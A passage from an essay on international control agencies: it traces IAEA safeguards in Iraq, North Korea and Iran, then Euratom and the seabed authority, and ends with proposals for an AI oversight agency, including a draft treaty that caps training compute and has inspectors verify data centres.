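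The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept inspectors. When the treaty was being negotiated in 1967, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that their companies would bear the cost of inspection and might lose trade secrets, while their American competitors would not, according to the State Department's note *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The United States responded by offering to open its civilian plants to inspection, under an agreement that took effect in December 1980. This made competition fairer, but the agency still could not inspect the American arsenal.

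The treaty also allows a country to build an enrichment plant if inspectors can visit it, whereas under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan the existence of a national plant would itself have been the warning. A government can therefore lawfully acquire most of what it needs for a bomb and then build one, either secretly or after leaving the treaty. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give its reasons to the Security Council but does not need the Council's permission.

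### Iraq after a lost war

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and accepted inspectors. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in secret. Its engineers revived an electromagnetic method that the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where inspectors came about twice a year to check reactor fuel. They found the fuel in order, but they visited only the buildings that Iraq had declared.

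After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to take highly enriched fuel that was under safeguards and make a single bomb from it. The US-led coalition attacked before Iraq could do so.

In April 1991 the Security Council passed Resolution 687 by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. Iraq had to place all material usable in nuclear weapons under the agency's "exclusive control" and let inspectors destroy the means of making more. In this one country, the agency briefly had powers close to those of the Atomic Development Authority. In June Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, and in September they held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found secret documents. The Council backed the inspectors each time, and Iraq gave way. By early 1994 the agency had shipped out the last of the highly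 enriched uranium.

Few countries will ever be in Iraq's position. It had just lost a war, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council wanted to protect it. The veto even helped keep pressure on Iraq, because the oil embargo would last until the Council voted to lift it, and the United States or Britain could block that vote.

The Council was no longer united by the end of the decade. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return until November 2002. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded within two weeks, and their own search later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. The agency had been right, but it could neither order nor prevent an attack, whether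 or not the attack was justified.

### South Africa and North Korea

In the early 1990s, inspectors had to reconstruct two countries' nuclear histories at almost the same time. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, and North Korea, a member since 1985, brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992. Both had already made material that could be used in a bomb, and the first figures for each contained discrepancies.

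South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993, by which time inspectors had been checking the country's uranium for more than a year. His government then gave the inspectors years of operating records from its enrichment plant and let them question the staff. The inspectors calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, compared this with the declared stock, and found the two consistent. They also made sure that the shafts drilled for a nuclear test in the Kalahari were unusable.

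The inspectors had not discovered the bombs, and no audit of past production can account for every kilogram. But South Africa wanted other countries to believe its account, so it had good reason to explain discrepancies rather than cite the limits of its safeguards agreement to avoid answering.

North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim by taking samples. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several operations over about three years, and American satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold the missing waste. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty.

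The Board referred the case to the Security Council in April. The Council then passed a resolution, with China abstaining, that only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and cooperate. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze.

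That agreement broke down in 2002, when the Americans accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and withdrew from the treaty on 10 January 2003, claiming it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993. The Board referred the case again, and the Council took no action. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. North Korea had carried out five more tests by 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

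The agency had therefore detected the problem more than thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Other governments held back because China did not want its neighbour to collapse and because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The agency now monitors North Korea from outside the country. *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*, a Vietnamese news report in An ninh Thủ đô, says that in November 2026 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described a new extension to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and that the extension's exterior was complete by late October.

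### Iran before and after the attacks

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in 2006. Russia and China did not use their vetoes then. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, passed one set of sanctions after another.

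In 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, to keep only a small stock and to apply the Additional Protocol. In exchange, the Council suspended its sanctions. Under a "snapback" provision, if one of the other parties complained that Iran was breaking the agreement, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so, as with the oil embargo on Iraq, no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions.

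The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran then began to exceed them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each, though Iran would first have to enrich it a little further.

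Iran had done this openly. The agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and before the attacks its inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The inspectors knew less about the rest of the programme. In 2021 they had lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, and they were still asking about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared.

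On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over those places. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The Security Council had not authorised either attack. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

On 9 September 2025, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo, and inspectors returned to many of the sites that had not been bombed. PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that the European powers used the snapback to restore UN sanctions later that month, and that Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo agreement. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors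 have since worked only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, which is different from finding that it had. The agency does not know where the 440.9 kilograms are, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes. Inspectors were due to see the plant on the day the first attack began. Satellite pictures still provide some information. In February they showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and in October Grossi saw no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد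 تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

Iran argues that it cannot carry out normal safeguards while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, saying that Iran would not accept "being bombed on the one hand" while others demanded details of its material and sites. The agency replies that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The agency has the better legal case, and Iran's argument hardly explains why inspectors can visit Bushehr but not, for example, the research reactor in Tehran. But Iran's practical worry is real, because if inspectors told the Board where the uranium is, the Israeli and American air forces would find out too. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same problem in the talks of 1946. The United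 States has made it worse by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme, whereas Szilard wanted to reward informers in a country that had agreed to the rewards.

On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which had let the Council punish Iran after the 2006 referral, voted against. Because the snapback was drafted to get around the veto, it had restored the sanctions in law without their consent. But the sanctions still depended on governments to apply them, and Russia and China do not accept the snapback. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that they were blocking the committee that oversees the sanctions.

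The attacks showed that a violator may be severely punished even when the Council does nothing, but they also made the next violation harder to detect. In the invented figures used earlier, a 0.9 chance of punishment was enough to deter a government. If bombing drives out the inspectors and the chance of detection falls from 0.95 to 0.3, the expected penalty drops to 2.7, below the gain of 3, and the government builds the bomb even though its enemies are just as willing to attack. It may also want the bomb more because it has seen that nobody attacked North Korea after it tested one.

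In late November 2026 Iran was still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bills to withdraw were already before its parliament, and the chairman of the national security committee said parliament could pass one very quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) counted eight, or nine with North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. The list has not grown since. The nine are the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa is the only country that has built its own bombs and then given them up.

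North Korea is the only party to the treaty that has gone on to test a bomb. This is partly because most governments that signed did not want one badly, and governments that did, such as India and Pakistan, stayed out. The agency's inspectors have been better at counting declared material than at finding secret programmes. The Board has found six countries in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The inspectors' own measurements exposed the central problem only in North Korea. Romania reported itself after its revolution, Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 before the agency knew of it.

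Alliances probably did more than inspections to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs within a few years, but American forces protected them. When South Korea tried to buy a plant for separating plutonium in the 1970s, the United States threatened their alliance until South Korea dropped the purchase. In 1988 it made Taiwan shut down a research reactor after a Taiwanese official working for the CIA revealed a secret weapons programme. Both countries had inspectors, but the two governments gave way because they depended on the United States for their defence. The Soviet Union also restrained its allies, partly by taking back spent fuel from the reactors it supplied.

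Pressure of this kind works best on friends and clients. It did little to stop Israel or Pakistan, whose help the United States wanted for other reasons, and no great power could use it on another. Inspectors provided evidence that a country's rivals might believe, which alliances could not do. Without that evidence, Japan and South Korea would have had to rely on each other's word or on what Washington told them. With inspections, a government that preferred not to have the bomb could go without it, because it would probably get some warning if a neighbour decided to build one.

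The critics of 1945 were right that an agency like the IAEA could not compel a strong state, or even a weak one with a strong protector. The IAEA has never had the power to stop anyone from making a bomb, and force and threats have always come from states with their own purposes. But inspection, alliances and occasional force have held the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, without a world government and without taking any bombs from the five powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The critics did not consider this outcome when they presented the choice as one between a monopoly and an arms race.

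## Euratom and the seabed authority: agencies with ownership or exclusive rights

The IAEA owns very little nuclear material, but governments have formally given two other agencies much broader rights. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil nuclear industries. The International Seabed Authority's founding treaty gives it the exclusive right to license mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. If an agency can hold a monopoly by treaty without being a government, these two should come close to doing so. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist working in Britain, made the best-known argument that such agencies could gradually replace a world state.

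### Authority transferred one task at a time

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), Mitrany argued against writing a constitution for the world. He thought states would quarrel endlessly over sovereignty in general but might agree about railways, shipping or broadcasting. He proposed giving each task to an international agency with only the powers it needed. A state that joined a shipping agency would give up some control over ships and keep the rest of its sovereignty. After enough of these transfers, the agencies would hold much of the real authority, and their members would have too many shared interests to fight.

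One of Mitrany's examples was Lilienthal's Tennessee Valley Authority, which managed a river system across seven American states without any change to the Constitution. His theory, functionalism, answers Niebuhr's objection about community the same way Oppenheimer did. It was less clear why a state would hand over its own defence, the task it cared about most. Nuclear energy is a good test of the theory because the same plutonium can go into a reactor or a bomb.

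### What Euratom owns

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Natural uranium belongs to whoever mined or bought it, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the ore as well.

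Article 87 then gives back most of the benefits of ownership. Anyone who has properly acquired the material has an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to rules on safeguards, supply and safety. If a Belgian electricity company buys enriched uranium, the Community becomes the legal owner, but the company pays for the uranium, stores it itself and burns it in its own reactor. If the price goes up, the company keeps the gain. The Community's title is a little like the British Crown's ultimate ownership of land in England, which rarely affects homeowners.

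The treaty also created a Supply Agency with the first option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. The founders expected uranium to be scarce, and a single buyer could have shared it out fairly. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and companies soon negotiated their own contracts and sent them to the Agency to sign. France made some contracts without the Agency, arguing that this part of the treaty had lapsed. The Community's Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971, so the Agency kept its exclusive right in law, but its main power in practice was to refuse to sign contracts.

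### A French bomb inside the Community

The treaty forbids Euratom to apply safeguards to material that a member is processing specially for defence, or that it has placed in a military establishment after such processing. The Community owns only material under safeguards, so it had no claim to the plutonium in a weapon, and a government that wanted a bomb did not have to seize anything from it.

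The French government had made sure of this. Jean Monnet, who had led the campaign for European institutions, wanted members to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The French parliament would not accept that, and in July 1956 the prime minister, Guy Mollet, promised that the treaty would leave France free to make nuclear weapons. Euratom came into being on 1 January 1958. That April another prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered preparations for a test, and on 13 February 1960 France exploded a bomb of about 70 kilotons in the Algerian Sahara without breaking any Euratom rule.

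Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the French reactors that made the plutonium would themselves have been a violation. Euratom divided powers that the plan had tried to keep together: the Community had legal title to civil material, companies decided how to use it, and the French state controlled its own military material. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, so Euratom's ownership hardly explains why West Germany did not build a bomb.

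Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined Euratom in 1973. The European Commission, which runs Euratom, later took Britain to court over the dismantling of a small naval training reactor in Greenwich, and in 2005 the court ruled that the treaty did not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. When Britain left, the Community's ownership of nuclear material there ended, and at the end of 2020 title to more than 100 tonnes of British civil plutonium passed to the organisations that already held it. That is enough for over 12,000 bombs at eight kilograms each.

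### Why the inspections worked

Euratom's inspection powers have been much more useful than its ownership. The Commission employs its own inspectors, who can enter any place that holds material under safeguards, see the records and question the staff. If a company keeps them out, the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also punish a company directly by issuing a warning, cutting off financial or technical help, putting the company under outside management for up to four months, or withdrawing its nuclear material.

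The Commission has used these powers. In 1990 a fuel factory at Lingen in West Germany shipped low-enriched uranium to the United States in containers that were supposed to be empty. The Commission put the company under outside management, and the Court upheld the decision. In 2004 the Commission ordered Britain to produce a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield whose contents inspectors could not properly check. Although Britain had nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, it accepted orders from an international body about its civil plants.

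Hamilton's distinction between punishing people and punishing states explains much of this. Most of the violators Euratom deals with are companies, and their own governments are usually willing to enforce the rules, so *r*, the chance of punishment in the earlier calculation, is high. *G*, the gain from breaking the rules, is usually small, because a company that keeps bad records is trying to save money rather than gain power over other countries. The members also wanted inspection to succeed. West Germany's neighbours wanted evidence that its industry was peaceful, and German companies wanted American fuel, which came with conditions on its use. The European Union now has powers to inspect and fine AI companies as well.

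Euratom was less successful when a state outside the Community was involved. In November 1968 a ship left Antwerp for Genoa with about 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, which a West German company had bought with Euratom's approval. The cargo never arrived and almost certainly went to Israel. Euratom noticed the loss only months later and had no police to investigate it. The public did not learn of it until 1977.

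Euratom's record gives functionalism mixed support. Governments transferred real authority over civil nuclear industry and have kept to the arrangement for more than sixty years, but they have not extended it to weapons, as Mitrany's theory gave reason to hope they would. His defenders could reply that war between France and West Germany became almost unthinkable, a larger achievement than controlling plutonium. But trade and the American alliance probably did more than Euratom to bring that about.

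### Borgese moves from world government to the ocean

Elisabeth Mann Borgese saw Euratom's ownership clause as an early sign of a larger change. Her father, Thomas Mann, had signed the October 1945 letter asking for a world federal constitution. In the late 1940s she worked on a draft of one at the University of Chicago, where her husband, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, was secretary of the drafting committee. The draft, published in 1948, declared earth, water, air and energy the common property of mankind.

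About twenty years later she had become discouraged about developing that constitution further. In *The World Communities*, an undated typescript from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California, she proposed what she called an entirely new approach to world government. It would be made up of worldwide communities, each managing one activity, instead of nations or regions. The first would govern the ocean, and others might follow for energy, communications and science. She expected a rudimentary ocean regime within five years and a working world government in thirty to fifty.

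Borgese insisted that this had nothing to do with Mitrany's approach, though it sounds like his. She wanted a constitution that joined the communities under a two-chamber parliament, whereas he wanted to avoid constitutions. She also had a theory of what she called "passive disarmament". Weather control, for example, could water crops or serve as a weapon, and she argued that international management of the peaceful uses was the only way to prevent the military ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had hoped for something similar, but they allowed no military exemption. Euratom exempted military uses, and its control of peaceful uses did not disarm France.

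The seabed looked like a more promising place to begin. No state owned it and nobody was mining it, so governments would give up only possible future gains, not an industry or an army. On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that an international body administer the ocean floor beyond national limits as a trustee for mankind. The main attraction was manganese nodules, potato-sized lumps that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt.

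### A company that would mine for mankind

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made this part of the seabed "the common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over it. The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, has the sole power to approve exploration and mining there. It can also mine for itself through a body called the Enterprise. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says the Enterprise's purpose is to explore, exploit, transport, process and market minerals "on behalf of the international community".

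To find sites for the Enterprise, the original convention required a company or state that wanted to mine to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant could mine the other. Because applicants did not know which part they would get, they had little reason to make one worse than the other.

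Member states were to finance the Enterprise's first mine with interest-free loans and loan guarantees. The convention's text, as reproduced by IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute, required contractors to offer the Enterprise their mining technology on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" if it could not buy suitable equipment on the open market. The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

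Industrial states disliked these terms. President Reagan announced in 1982 that the United States would not sign, and objected in particular to the compulsory transfer of technology. Most other industrial states also stayed out. The Authority therefore risked starting work without most of the countries that could pay for it or had companies able to mine.

### What governments gave up in 1994

Negotiators spent several years looking for a compromise and in July 1994 completed the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which changed the convention's seabed rules. It removed the production limits and the duty to transfer technology. States no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would have to begin through joint ventures. According to India Environment Portal's *A treaty diluted*, the Enterprise would have to function much like any other corporation.

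The Agreement also changed who could block a decision by the Authority's Council. Of the Council's 36 members, four are chosen as large consumers of the minerals, four as large investors and four as large exporters. Any three countries in one of these groups can now block a decision on substance. The Agreement also guaranteed a seat to the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994. That state was the United States, though the Agreement did not name it.

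UNCLOS Debate's *1994 agreement fixed the previous objections to the mining regime* argues for American membership, noting that the United States could block most substantive decisions, including any new mining rules. UNCLOS Debate's *The 1994 Agreement did not resolve serious problems with UNCLOS* presents the opponents' objection that the countries sponsoring mining companies would still have a duty to help the Enterprise and developing states acquire technology. The United States signed the Agreement, but the Senate has never approved the Agreement or the convention.

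The concessions brought in Germany, Japan, Britain, France and most of the other industrial states, and the Authority's members now include 171 states and the European Union. But the concessions also left the Enterprise with no funds of its own and let a few rich countries obstruct the rest in the Council. The Enterprise has never mined anything, and in August 2026 the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* described it as still in development.

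The Authority has not licensed anyone else to mine commercially either. It has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, but its members are still negotiating the rules for mining. Their meetings in July 2026 ended without agreement, and talks will continue in 2027. By the July meetings, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about the damage that mining might do. Delay may be a sensible use of an exclusive right, since a body that had to approve every application would have little control, but it works only if miners cannot get a licence elsewhere.

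### The United States issues its own licences

Companies can now apply to Washington to mine the international seabed under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980 as an interim measure while the convention was under negotiation and which is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, to speed up its reviews of mining in international waters. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining in a single application. The next day The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026).

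Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría counted at least seven, with about a dozen applications between them, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the main nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas that companies have requested or received from the United States are about half as large as those the Authority has designated for mining. Some of the claims overlap. At the July meetings, African governments complained that applications outside the convention covered about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, an area nearly the size of Austria.

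In early December 2026 nobody had started commercial seabed mining. NOAA had certified one exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, and conservation groups sued over it on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger application. Certification would only move that application on to environmental review, as PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) explains. The company expects the whole process to finish by the end of March 2027. A NOAA official was more cautious, promising a first commercial permit within twelve months, according to van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

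The American government argues that the convention is a contract among its members, and that seabed mining is otherwise a freedom of the high seas that any country may exercise. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, has called unilateral mining a violation of international law. A serious argument for her view is that a rule with very wide support may bind outsiders as customary law. In 1970 the United States voted for a UN declaration that the seabed was the common heritage of mankind and that an international regime would govern it, and nearly every country has since joined that regime. But even if a court accepted this argument, it could not make the United States stop, and an American veto would prevent the Security Council from acting.

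### What the members can still do

The Authority has more influence over companies than over the American government. The Metals Company also has subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by two Pacific states, Naoero (long known as Nauru) and Tonga. Part of its American application covers the same seabed. If Greenpeace is right that the company is using these contracts to keep competitors out while it seeks permission from the United States, the Authority's exclusive right is protecting a company that plans to mine without the Authority's approval.

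The Authority opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the Naoero subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources, took the matter to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that on 18 July the judges told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions. The company had asked them to suspend the inquiry, but they did not. The Authority nevertheless extended the company's exploration contract that month, according to Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, a Czech report on the meeting.

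Member governments could apply more pressure than the Authority can. The convention forbids them to recognise rights to minerals mined outside its rules. The Metals Company has relied on a ship from Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, and has tested its nodules at a smelter in Japan. Both countries are members. If they and others closed their ports and factories to the company, mining might be unprofitable. The United States could respond by building its own ships and refineries, and might well do so if it wanted the metals for defence. The Authority's monopoly would then depend on how much its members were prepared to lose to protect it. Critics made the same complaint about the United Nations in 1945.

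The comparison with the bomb is limited because nodules are a resource, not a weapon. If the United States mined a tenth of the seabed's nodules, the Authority could still license the other nine tenths, and no country would be in danger of attack. A monopoly of nuclear weapons would fail as soon as one hostile state had a few of them. Governments would therefore have much stronger reasons to stop an outsider from building bombs, but the outsider would also have stronger reasons to resist. The seabed case still shows that a treaty can give an agency exclusive rights against its own members without giving it any power over a strong state that never joined. The United States stayed out even though it was offered a guaranteed seat and a large say in decisions.

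Mitrany might have called the Authority a poor test of his theory. He expected agencies to win support by doing useful work, and governments created this one before there was any work to do. Without mining revenue to share, the Authority has given most people no reason to notice or defend it. Euratom had an industry to serve from the start, and its members needed it in order to buy and sell fuel with confidence. But when an agency's task conflicted with what a strong state considered vital, the state kept the decision for itself, as France did with its bomb and the United States may now be doing with minerals.

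## Proposals for an international agency to inspect and limit AI

In May 2023, six months after releasing ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect it, order audits and restrict the release of its systems. Companies would keep building AI themselves, much as countries run their own reactors under IAEA safeguards. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he liked the idea but that only member states could create such an agency.

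Guterres then appointed an advisory body. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), proposed a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments. It did not yet recommend an agency, though the members thought governments might eventually need one that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. This was cautious but defensible, because nobody had settled what the inspectors would look for, whereas in 1946 everyone agreed that a bomb needed uranium.

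### What governments have created so far

The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region, serve for three years and answer to no government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In their first report, they wrote that there are few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel's role is scientific, not regulatory, as Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes.

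Governments received the report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part in the two-day meeting, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory or make binding rules. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission could not make binding rules in 1946 either, but its members did have instructions to propose a system of control.

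China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the United Nations, although Guterres attended the ceremony and the agreement endorses the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organisation's aims as cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and inspection is not among them.

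Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He wanted each country to regulate AI for its own people. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. But supporting oversight in general is easier than admitting American inspectors to Chinese data centres, and Stalin also endorsed strict international control in 1946.

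The heads of two American AI companies spoke at the same meeting. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These requests are more modest than OpenAI's 2023 proposal.

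The next day President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a regular dialogue about risks. The channel could help if, for example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) from one country broke into the other's power grid, and the government there had to decide whether this was an attack. It does not, however, place any limits on AI. Before the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable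 future".

### A draft agreement to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing systems. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that companies are not on track to make a superintelligence safe before they build one. They acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign.

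Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Before training a model, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do, so the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run rather than the model's abilities. It measures computing power in H100s, chips that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

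| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7 days | Up to 3 hours |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 3 hours to 12 days |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 12 days |

The times for 16 chips come from Scher and colleagues, and the times for 1,000 are scaled in proportion. A lower limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover training on a scale that was already common. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation makes training dangerous, and because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computation. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set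 limits below existing levels, which required countries to scrap ships.

The agency, called the Coalition Technical Body, would own no chips. Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Governments would also give the agency a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Nobody could move a chip without the agency's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until the agency had certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their data centres, but the owner of a small group of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

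If anyone exceeds the training limits without permission, the other members are to assume that the developer is seeking superintelligence, whatever it says. This clause resembles the danger signal in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, but the draft would allow national data centres as long as inspectors could monitor them, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows national enrichment plants under inspection.

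### What inspectors could see

Inspectors in a data centre would have to distinguish training from ordinary use, in which the chips run a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training requires the chips to exchange much more data than ordinary use does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables between them. They could also install cameras, measure the power supply and rerun some of the operator's declared work. Chips that report on their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that can resist a hostile government. If inspectors could not verify what a centre was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

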